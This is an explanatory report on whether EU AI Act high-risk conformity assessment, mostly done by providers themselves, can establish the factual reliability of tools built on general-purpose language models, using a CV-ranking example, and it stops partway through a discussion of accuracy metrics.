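# Can high-risk conformity assessment under the EU AI Act certify the factual reliability of general-purpose models?

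## What does a high-risk conformity assessment check, and who carries it out?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, places few or no duties on most systems, and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Before a high-risk system goes on the EU market or into use, it has to pass a conformity assessment, a procedure that shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including "an appropriate level of accuracy".

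Many such systems now contain a large language model, which sometimes makes factual errors, often called hallucinations. These are statements that are false or that the model's source does not support. Factual reliability is how rarely a system makes such errors on the inputs it receives in use. The definition specifies inputs in use because a system can do well on a published test and badly on a particular employer's documents.

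### One tool and three companies

Suppose a software company builds a tool that reads CVs, summarises each application, compares it with the job advertisement and suggests a ranking. The company pays another company for access to the language model behind the tool. A bank buys the tool, and its recruiters use it to decide whom to interview. The tool might make a factual error, such as crediting an applicant with two years of experience where the CV shows five, or with a degree that appears nowhere in the file.

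Each of the three companies has its own role under the Act. The company behind the language model is the model developer (the Act calls it the provider of a general-purpose AI model). A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. The software company is the provider. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, according to the consolidated text of the Act that the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its authority.

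The tool is a high-risk system. A system can be high-risk because its intended purpose is among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, or because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs third-party assessment (Annex I). Recruitment is an Annex III use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software as an example. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends for the system, as described in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

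The conformity assessment covers the tool, but the language model inside it does not get its own assessment, since the Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter with different duties.

### A product-safety law

The Act uses the method of EU product law, which has long governed toys, lifts and medical devices. The legislator writes "essential requirements" in general terms, and European standards bodies fill in the technical detail at the Commission's request. The manufacturer assesses its product, in some cases with an outside body, then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. National authorities check products once they are on sale.

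A standard of this kind is a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, following it creates a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The presumption is limited to those requirements, so a standard that does not address factual errors would create no presumption about them. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must set out in its quality management system by what other means it will comply.

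The Act defines the CE mark as the provider's indication that its system conforms, though the mark looks like a seal of approval from an authority. The provider affixes it under every conformity assessment route, including those in which an outside body has examined the system.

### The requirements

The assessment checks whether a system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Article 8 is the general clause, under which systems must comply in light of their intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Articles 9 to 15 contain the substantive requirements.

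- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and tests the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance.
- **Article 10, data:** training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
- **Article 11, technical documentation:** before the system goes on sale, the provider compiles a file that demonstrates compliance, and then keeps it up to date.
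- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- **Article 13, information for deployers:** the instructions for use must give the system's intended purpose, its limitations and its expected accuracy.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** people must be able to understand the system's output, override it and stop the system.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system must reach an appropriate level of all three and hold it throughout its lifecycle.

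Articles 9 and 15 matter most for the CV tool's factual errors, but neither gives a number. Article 9 requires "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose and a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who judges this. Article 15 doesn't specify what level of accuracy is appropriate, and whether "accuracy" includes factual truth at all is a separate question. Someone has to settle these points for each system, so it matters who does the assessment.

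### Internal control

Article 43 sets out the Act's own two conformity assessment procedures. The CV tool goes through the lighter one, internal control, which the provider carries out alone. Annex VI specifies three checks for this procedure.

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. This is the company's set of written policies and procedures, and it has to cover thirteen subjects. They include how and how often the company tests the system, which standards it applies, how it manages data, how it reports serious incidents and who in management answers for what.
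2. The provider examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15.
3. The provider verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

If all three checks succeed, the software company draws up the EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the tool. It must keep the declaration, the technical documentation and the quality-management papers available to the authorities for ten years after the tool goes on the market. A substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, requires a new assessment.

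None of the three checks tests the tool. The company does that earlier, under Article 9 and its own test procedures, and puts the results in the file used for the assessment. If the company measured how well the tool's rankings agree with those of experienced recruiters but never counted the false statements in its summaries, the documentation would contain a respectable accuracy figure and nothing on factual reliability. The company also carries out the second check itself, so the only person in a position to object at that stage would be a colleague of whoever chose the metric.

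### Assessment by a notified body

The heavier procedure involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for third-party assessments. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the body examines the quality management system for the design, development and testing of the AI system, and separately examines the AI system's technical documentation. The body then keeps the approved quality management system under surveillance.

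Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, compare assessment by a notified body with the procedures in older product laws. They point out that, unlike internal control, it allows the notified body to run its own tests when it examines the documentation and includes later surveillance with further tests of the AI system. The surveillance also covers the provider's post-market monitoring, so the assessor can receive evidence from real use.

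Even so, most of the work is reading the provider's file and auditing its organisation, and the requirements are the same. A notified body assessing the CV tool would also have to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means for CV summaries, but as an outsider with the power to test.

### Which systems take which route

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, internal control is the only procedure for systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential services such as credit. Providers of biometric systems, which fall under point 1, may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where those are available. Otherwise they must go to a notified body.

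| System | Procedure | Assessor | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring, education and other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, harmonised standards fully applied | Provider's choice of Annex VI or Annex VII | The provider or a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, standards missing or only partly applied | Annex VII | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
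| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The product law's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Missing standards therefore affect the two parts of Annex III differently. Without a standard to follow, a provider of face-recognition software must submit to an outside assessor, while a provider of recruitment software still assesses its own system but loses the presumption of conformity.

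Regulated products follow the procedure in their own sector's law. Jacobs and colleagues found that some of those procedures cover only the product and not the organisation behind it. They also warned that a proposed amendment would allow the reverse, an audit of the organisation with no examination of the AI system. The final amendment avoided this by providing for both an assessment of the quality management system and an examination of the technical documentation in the new Article 43(3) (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Where a product law lets manufacturers skip the outside assessor by following harmonised standards, they may still do so if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

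The same regulation lists codes that define what each notified body is competent to assess. One of them, AIH 0301, covers generative AI systems, including those built on general-purpose models. EU law thus provides for outside assessors competent in language-model systems. They will assess a medical device or a biometric system that contains such a model, but not the CV tool or a credit-scoring system.

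So for most Annex III systems, "certified" is misleading because it suggests that an outsider has vouched for the product. In the example, the bank receives a declaration that the software company signed about its own tool.

### How much is a self-declaration worth?

The Act limits third-party assessment of high-risk systems "at least in an initial phase". According to the European Commission's *Recital 125* page, this is because the professionals who certify products before sale have their experience in product safety, and these systems pose risks of a different nature. The Commission can end that phase for points 2 to 8 of Annex III by a delegated act, which supplements or amends parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. In doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

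Jacobs and colleagues give the most detailed case against relying on internal control. When a system learns in use, or when nobody can adequately predict its behaviour from its construction, a single inspection establishes little. An assessor then needs to know how the provider's organisation deals with surprises, and to keep monitoring it, because it takes time to see whether the organisation follows its own procedures. Internal control does include a check of the organisation, but the provider does it itself, only once, and Annex VI has no equivalent of the surveillance in Annex VII. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that, in many cases, one cannot infer from a passed conformity assessment that a system meets all mandatory safety requirements.

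All four write in a personal capacity, but they work at the German Accreditation Body, which accredits outside assessors. A reader may therefore discount their enthusiasm for third parties a little. Their reading of the annexes is easy to check, though, and it is correct. It also fits the CV tool closely, because a language model is a typical example of a system whose errors are hard to predict from its design. Jacobs and colleagues, however, cite scholars who object to outside assessors because notified bodies are private firms under contract to the companies they assess.

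However, a false declaration is risky to make. The software company must keep its file for ten years and, if an authority makes a reasoned request, use it to demonstrate conformity. It must also keep any of the tool's logs that it controls for at least six months and hand them over on request. If it has reason to think that the tool does not conform, it must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The bank must monitor the tool, and if the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the bank must suspend use and notify the provider and the authority. Breaches can bring fines. Jacobs and colleagues note that the CE mark is no defence against product liability either.

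In the example, the supervisor is a national market surveillance authority. If the model developer had built the CV tool itself, or belonged to the same group as the software company, the supervisor would be the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office powers to inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance.

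This reply is right about incentives. A provider that expects an authority to read its file has reason to write an honest one, and the threat of a fine makes careless declarations less likely. But the threat adds much less to the declaration's value as evidence. The bank can't learn from the size of a possible fine how often the tool misreads a CV, and if the provider never measured that, an inspector won't find a figure either. After-the-fact supervision also needs something to trigger it. A rejected applicant will seldom see the summary that the recruiter read, so an error in it may never be noticed. In 2026 the national authorities on which the reply depends were also late, which was one reason legislators postponed the whole regime.

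### The postponement

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for these systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament and Council signed it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. Before these new start dates, no provider has to carry out a high-risk assessment under the Act.

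According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, the start date was postponed because standards, common specifications and guidance were late, as were the national authorities and the framework for conformity assessment. In the legislators' view, keeping the original date did not justify the higher costs it would have caused. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research, and only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

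The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have started the countdown to the high-risk duties only once the Commission had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and Council both rejected this and chose fixed dates. Companies now know when the duties begin, but the standards may not be ready by then. If the standard on accuracy is not ready by December 2027, the software company will still have to declare that its tool is appropriately accurate, and will have to work out for itself what that means.

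The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant start date. A system qualifies for this exemption if at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market or in service before then. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it can keep selling the tool to other banks for years without any conformity assessment. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private bank's recruitment tool has no such deadline.

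## When is a system built on a general-purpose model high-risk, and who counts as its provider?

The CV tool is an easy case. It is a high-risk system, and the software company is its provider. But a recruiter at the bank could get a similar ranking from an ordinary chatbot by pasting in the CVs and the job advertisement and asking for the ten best applicants. Although nobody sold the bank a recruitment tool, she may have unknowingly made the bank the provider of one. Whether anyone has to show that her ranking is appropriately accurate depends on how the law classifies the chatbot and whom it treats as the provider.

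### Why the model itself is never high-risk

The Act regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose and general-purpose models based on their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research. Annex III lists high-risk uses, but a language model that can translate contracts, write poems and rank applicants has no single use, so the high-risk rules apply to the systems that companies build from it.

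A chatbot is a system that combines a model with an interface, standing instructions and filters. Under the Act, it is a general-purpose AI system because it can serve many purposes. A company that develops a model and also sells a chatbot is therefore responsible for the model under the Act's separate chapter on models, and for the chatbot, which may or may not be high-risk, under the rules on systems.

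Whether a chatbot is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider has to assess before putting it on the market. It can be high-risk even if nobody has used it for a high-risk task. The assessment is simple for a product with one use, but a chatbot's provider may have no purpose in mind more specific than making it useful to people.

### Systems that can do almost anything

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as high-risk if the company presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. In that case, the system's purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases" (general principles, paragraph 12). All of the company's material counts, including instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, advertising and technical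 documentation. The rule applies in particular where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's capabilities, as using a current chatbot to assess a folder of CVs plainly is.

A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or product positioning promote the banned use. For example, a ban on recruitment decisions doesn't help if the company's website shows a personnel manager using the chatbot to draw up a shortlist. Any limits on use must be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials".

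This could make many general chatbots high-risk when sold, regardless of who uses them or why. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that many suppliers explicitly advertise their general systems for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. Such a supplier would have to declare that its chatbot is appropriately accurate for ranking applicants, scoring borrowers, marking exams and every other Annex III use it had not excluded. Error rates differ by task, so it would need separate evidence for each. Properly excluding those uses in every document would cost far less, and the most likely effect of paragraph 12 is that suppliers will do so.

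The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless calls them a strong indication of the approach that the Commission, and probably the national authorities, will take. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months late, and took comments until 23 July. According to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed the latest steps in the Act's implementation, which did not include a final version. For now the May draft is the best available guide to the Commission's view, but it is unclear whether paragraph 12 will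 change.

### The exceptions, and why a human reviewer is not one

An Annex III purpose doesn't always make a system high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, a system has to meet one of four conditions, which the European Commission illustrates with examples:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level or detecting duplicate documents.
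- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in it, without producing a materially different result.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or deviations from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching files, before the actual assessment begins.

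The Commission reads all four conditions narrowly, and the CV tool meets none of them. A system that scores or ranks applicants does more than a narrow procedural task, and one that makes a specific recommendation on a case does more than a preparatory task. The tool also appears to profile people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their likely performance at work. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions.

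The bank's recruiters take the final decision, but in the Commission's reading this has no effect on whether Annex III applies, because human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. It can help a provider show that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by requiring a person to review the output. One of the Commission's examples, a job-matching system, closely resembles the CV tool. It gives recruiters scores and a list of the top five candidates, which they can override, but it is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision.

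The software company also cannot avoid high-risk classification by selling the summariser, the matcher and the ranker as three products that work together. The Commission treats such a combination as one system if its joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, and it treats AI agents that act in linked steps the same way.

Small differences in function can change whether a system is high-risk. A system that only writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has specified performs a narrow procedural task and is exempt. If the system chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because it helps determine who can get the job.

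Factual errors cause the most difficulty in tools that only just qualify for the exceptions. For example, a tool might use a language model to read CVs and fill in a table of each applicant's degrees and years of experience, without scoring anyone. The model can enter two years where the CV shows five, but the tool may still fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act's recitals give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and DLA Piper lists structuring CV data among the tasks that may be exempt.

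The Commission seems to have faithful copying in mind, since its example of a purely factual tool is software that displays "unaltered employment history". A table or summary written by a language model is not unaltered in that sense, so an authority could reasonably refuse the exemption. But the draft includes no separate check of the remaining risk. A system that meets one of the conditions can be exempt even though "certain risks might remain", regardless of how often it makes mistakes. The table-filling tool could therefore be exempt from the accuracy requirement, even though an error in the table might keep an applicant from getting an interview. It would lose the exemption if the table were used to rank applicants automatically.

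The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. It must record its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy. The bank would learn from the entry that the provider had claimed an exception, and therefore that no one had carried out a conformity assessment.

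### How another company becomes the provider

Article 25(1) transfers the provider's role to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party in three situations, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026.

The simplest way to become the provider is to rebrand the system. If the bank puts its own name on the CV tool and passes it to its subsidiaries, the bank becomes the provider, even if it hasn't changed the code. The bank and the software company may agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.

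The bank can become the provider by substantially modifying the tool. If its engineers rebuild the tool so that it also ranks existing employees for promotion, which the software company never planned for, they change the intended purpose of a high-risk system that remains high-risk. The bank is then the provider of the modified tool and needs a new conformity assessment. Changing the language model can raise the same issue.

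The third situation is repurposing, where someone changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. Article 25(1)(c), which covers this situation, explicitly includes general-purpose AI systems, so it is the provision that matters for the chatbot.

In each situation the new provider takes on all of a provider's obligations, including the conformity assessment, and the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that specific system. (For safety components of regulated products such as lifts, a separate rule makes the product's manufacturer the provider if the component carries the manufacturer's name.)

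Real supply chains don't always fit these roles. The software company might buy access to the model through a cloud service, have a consultancy adapt it, and let each customer write its own instructions for the ranking. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes AI value chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the roles the Act specifies. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

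### A recruiter, a chatbot and eighty CVs

Suppose the bank's recruiter gives eighty CVs to a general chatbot, asks for a ranking and interviews the top ten. The company that sells the chatbot also developed the model behind it. Under the Commission's draft, the first step is to determine whether the chatbot was already high-risk when the company sold it, because Article 25(1)(c) applies only to systems that were not already high-risk.

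| How the chatbot company presents its product | High-risk as sold? | Provider for the CV ranking | Must the chatbot company help the bank with an assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an assistant for any task, with a ban on recruitment only in the terms of service | Yes | The chatbot company | It must carry out the assessment itself |
| As an aid for writing letters, with no mention of high-risk uses | No | The bank, if it has changed the purpose | Yes |
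| As a general assistant, with a clear exclusion of all high-risk uses in all its materials | No | The bank, if it has changed the purpose | No |

In the first row, the bank is an ordinary deployer of a high-risk system. In the other two, the bank may have become a provider by using a product it neither built nor altered. It would then need a quality management system, technical documentation and a declaration that the chatbot ranks applicants with appropriate accuracy.

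It is uncertain whether the bank has changed the chatbot's purpose. The Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider has stated, and it has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. One recruiter's prompt could count as misuse of the chatbot without changing its purpose. The case for a change of purpose is stronger if the bank writes a standard ranking prompt and tells all its recruiters to use it. The draft repeats the wording of Article 25(1) without explaining how to tell misuse from a change of purpose, and leaves the details to the guidelines still in preparation.

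### Who decides what a chatbot is for?

DLA Piper sets out an argument that would change the answer in the first row. Under this argument, the user of a multi-purpose system, not the supplier, defines its intended purpose in the regulatory sense, because the user determines its specific use. A bank that ranks CVs with a chatbot would then be the provider, regardless of how its supplier advertised the chatbot. DLA Piper reads the draft as largely confirming this view, with the "important nuance" that paragraph 12 effectively creates a presumption against suppliers who market their systems broadly.

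If the chatbot is already high-risk when the company sells it, the company is a provider from that point, and a bank that later uses it for recruitment hasn't made it high-risk. The Act's definition of intended purpose also supports the Commission's position, since it refers to the use intended "by the provider" and doesn't mention a user's plans.

Suppliers have a better argument against inferring intention from silence, as the Commission does. Under paragraph 12, reasonably foreseeable high-risk uses can become part of the intended purpose because the supplier did not exclude them. But the Act uses foreseeability to define misuse, which lies outside the intended purpose. A supplier could also argue that the legislators mentioned general-purpose AI systems in Article 25(1)(c) because they expected such systems to become high-risk mainly through what users do with them. If broad marketing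 makes most chatbots high-risk from the start, that clause would cover few cases. The Commission can answer that the clause still covers suppliers who properly exclude high-risk uses, and that a supplier who sells a product for every task can hardly deny intending the obvious ones. That answer is persuasive where the advertising shows recruiters at work, but less so where the supplier has said nothing.

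The dispute affects what evidence of factual reliability will exist. The chatbot company knows the model and can test it extensively, but it has never seen the bank's applicants or job advertisements. The bank has the right documents to test on but knows little about the system. If the chatbot company is the provider, it will probably make a broad accuracy claim based on tests that may not resemble the bank's use. If the bank is the provider, the tests could closely match its use, provided it realises it has to run them.

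### The first provider's duty to help

When the provider role passes to someone else, Article 25(2) requires the initial provider to cooperate with the new one. The July 2026 amendments made this duty more specific. According to the AI Act Service Desk text, the initial provider must, where relevant, supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, report known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. Trade secrets remain protected. If the chatbot company knew that its product tends to mix up dates in long documents, it would have to tell the bank.

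The duty doesn't apply if the initial provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk system. A chatbot company needs nearly the same statement under paragraph 12 to keep its product out of the high-risk category, so it can avoid both the assessment and the duty to help anyone who repurposes the product by making one clear exclusion throughout its materials. The bank in the last row of the table would then be responsible for the accuracy of the ranking, with no right under Article 25(2) to documentation or access.

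It is fair that a company need not support a use it has forbidden, and the sensible course for that bank is to stop using the chatbot for CVs. If the bank carried on, it could still count the chatbot's errors on its own test documents without the supplier's help, but producing the technical documentation would be much harder.

Article 25(2) does little to help the software company in the main example, because the company built its own system on a bought-in model rather than taking over someone else's system. The Act requires the company and the model developer to agree in writing what information and technical access the developer will provide.

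### Which authority supervises the system

Classification also affects who supervises the provider. The AI Office supervises AI systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines, as well as systems built on a model from the same company or group, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July amendments. If the chatbot is high-risk as sold, the AI Office would therefore normally supervise its supplier. If the bank has become the provider, the model and the system have different providers, so a national authority would presumably supervise the bank, as it does for the CV tool.

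The amendments leave several areas with national authorities even where one company makes both the model and the system. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, lists systems in regulated products, systems for the administration of justice, and systems used by law enforcement, border authorities and certain financial institutions. The last item could matter to a bank. It refers to Article 74(6), which concerns AI directly connected with financial services, so it would cover credit scoring but probably not recruitment.

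When the AI Office supervises a chatbot, it oversees both the model and the product, so it can trace a factual error in an answer back to the model. By contrast, an authority investigating the CV tool starts with the software company, which may know little about why the model misread a date.

### Does the accuracy duty miss most uses?

Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that the high-risk category is too small. Article 15 requires accuracy only of high-risk systems, so in their view the law requires it "where oversight is already presumed" and not where false or misleading text may do the most harm. They argue that most real uses of language models involve consequential tasks that the Act doesn't classify, and that accuracy there is "neither required nor meaningfully regulated". Their examples are summarising legal documents, evaluating CVs and advising on health queries.

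The CV example is wrong because point 4(a) of Annex III names the analysis and filtering of job applications and the evaluation of candidates, and the European Commission reads both terms broadly. The example would still be wrong if Li and colleagues meant improvised use of a general chatbot. Under paragraph 12, the chatbot company may be the provider of a high-risk system, and under the argument that DLA Piper describes, the bank would be the provider. If the recruiter's prompt were mere misuse of a chatbot that was not high-risk, no one would owe an accuracy assessment, but this would be due to a gap in Article 25, since Annex III does cover CV evaluation. The paper also says Article 15 applies only to Annex III systems, which overlooks AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

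A tool that summarises case files for a judge can be high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that assist judicial authorities. The same tool in a law firm generally is not. Annex III also covers the triage of emergency calls, and a health product may be high-risk as a medical device, but a general chatbot that tells someone whether a rash needs a doctor usually falls into neither category. Paragraph 12 doesn't change this, since it only brings in uses that are already on the high-risk list. The Act sets no level of accuracy for these tasks.

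Li and colleagues cite no usage figures for their claim about "most" uses, but the list of high-risk uses is short and closed, and people use chatbots for far more than it covers. They also argue that the rules for models leave this gap open, because the code of practice for general-purpose models omits hallucination from its list of systemic risks. Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, but they consider that rule ill-suited to generated text because it depends on someone being able to find and correct a particular wrong record.

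The Commission can add uses to Annex III by delegated act, and it must review the list every year. Its May 2026 review proposed no additions. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission thought changes were premature while the classification guidelines were unfinished, but listed therapy chatbots among the issues to monitor. The criticism therefore still applies to legal and health advice from general chatbots.

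## What does the AI Act mean by accuracy, and does it cover factual truth?

The software company in the example has to declare that its CV tool is appropriately accurate, but the Act doesn't define "accuracy". The word could mean that what the tool writes is true, or that the tool does its job well. A tool might rank the right ten people first but get the dates of their previous jobs wrong.

### The wording of the Act

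Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Later paragraphs on the European Commission's *Article 15* page describe robustness as resilience to errors and faults, and cybersecurity as resilience to attacks, but they don't describe accuracy. Under the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, the same two criteria as in Article 8. Neither Article 15 nor the recital mentions true or false statements.

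The clearest definition of accuracy is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), addressed to CEN and Cenelec, the European bodies writing the standards for high-risk systems. It defines accuracy as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". It warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", the share of answers a system gets right, which is only one of several possible metrics.

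The Commission wrote this definition for the standards, and a court would not have to follow it. But *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same reading from the Act itself. Article 3(18) defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", and Article 15(3) refers to accuracy "metrics" in the plural.

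In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2025) contrasts the Commission's definition with a narrower one from an international standard, which defines accuracy as the closeness of a result to the true value or the value accepted as true. Under the standard's definition, a wrong date in a CV summary would always count as an inaccuracy. The Commission's definition can also include qualities such as speed and completeness. Schnurr suggests that providers pick the qualities that are relevant to the system's risks. Speed would count for a system in a connected car, but not where a slow answer harms nobody.

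The Commission's reading fits the Act better than the narrow reading, but "accuracy" is still a poor label for it. ICCL, an Irish civil liberties organisation, objects that the term remains misleading because a system for diagnosing cancer could have high "accuracy" and still miss a dangerous number of cases.

### Truth counts where the task depends on it

On this reading, a false statement lowers a system's accuracy only if it makes the system worse at its task. Article 15 does not separately require truthfulness, so how it applies to the CV tool's factual errors depends on which output they appear in. Suppose the tool ranks applicants, summarises each CV and drafts a reason for rejecting each applicant near the bottom of the list.

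A ranking is meant to put suitable applicants first, so the company would probably measure its accuracy against the choices of experienced recruiters, or against how well people later did in the job. The ranking contains no statements that could be checked against a CV, and a misread date affects the accuracy figure only if it moves someone up or down. If the tool halves everyone's years of experience, the order, and therefore the accuracy figure, may stay the same.

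The summary's task is to tell a recruiter what is in the CV. If it mentions a degree that is not in the CV, it fails at this task, so accuracy does cover factual errors here. But the summary only has to agree with the CV, so it is still accurate if it repeats an applicant's claim to a doctorate they invented. This would change if the company advertised the tool as a check on applicants' qualifications, because advertising helps determine the intended purpose.

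The draft reason for rejection is harder to classify. A draft might read, "The applicant has less than three years of experience in credit risk." That sentence may contradict the CV, or it may match the CV but mislead because the tool ranked the applicant low for a gap in employment. If the company presents the text as an explanation of the ranking, either error is a failure at the task. If it presents the text as suggested wording for a polite letter, it could argue that the task is to get the tone right and that the recruiter is responsible for the facts.

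That argument would probably fail. A letter that gives an applicant a false reason is a bad letter even if it is polite, and the standardisation request requires accuracy metrics to reflect risks to fundamental rights. But the company could still make the argument, because it writes the task description that an assessor uses to judge accuracy.

The technical documentation requirements limit this freedom somewhat. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider to describe the expected output and its quality (point 2(b)) and to include its test procedures, data and metrics, with signed and dated test reports (point 2(g)). The provider must also state the overall accuracy it expects, the accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons", and any foreseeable unintended outcomes (point 3). It must explain why its metrics are appropriate for the particular system (point 4).

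Point 4 is the most useful of these for factual reliability, because a company that has tested only the ranking would have to explain in writing why this is enough for a tool that also writes summaries. But no outsider has to read the explanation before the tool goes on sale. A small company's explanation may also be short, since the July 2026 amendments simplify documentation duties for smaller firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

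### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Even when the task is clear, there are many ways to measure how well a system performs it. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy looks purely technical but depends on judgements about which errors are acceptable. They find such judgements in four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score is high enough.

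Their main example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One app claims 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could reach a similar figure by always answering "no melanoma". Suppose 10,000 people use such a program and 20 of them have melanoma.

| | People with melanoma | People without melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Program answers "melanoma" | 0 | 0 |
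| Program answers "no melanoma" | 20 | 9,980 |

The program is right in 9,980 of 10,000 cases (99.8%) but misses every cancer. According to the press headline that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite, the app's figure was for "ruling out cancer". The useless program does equally well by that measure, since 99.8% of the people it clears are healthy.

A second program finds 18 of the 20 melanomas but also raises 300 false alarms. It is right in 9,698 cases, or 97%, so its statistical accuracy is lower than the first program's.

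Other metrics reverse the order. Recall is the share of actual melanomas that a program finds, which is 90% for the second program and zero for the first. Precision is the share of a program's alarms that are correct. It is only 5.7% (18 of 318) for the second program and undefined for the first, which never raises an alarm. Choosing between these metrics means deciding how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary examination. A developer can quantify this by multiplying the penalty for missed cancers by some factor. But as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, this assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service on a single scale, which some ethicists dispute.

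The second choice, balancing, arises as soon as there are two metrics. A common solution is the F-score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

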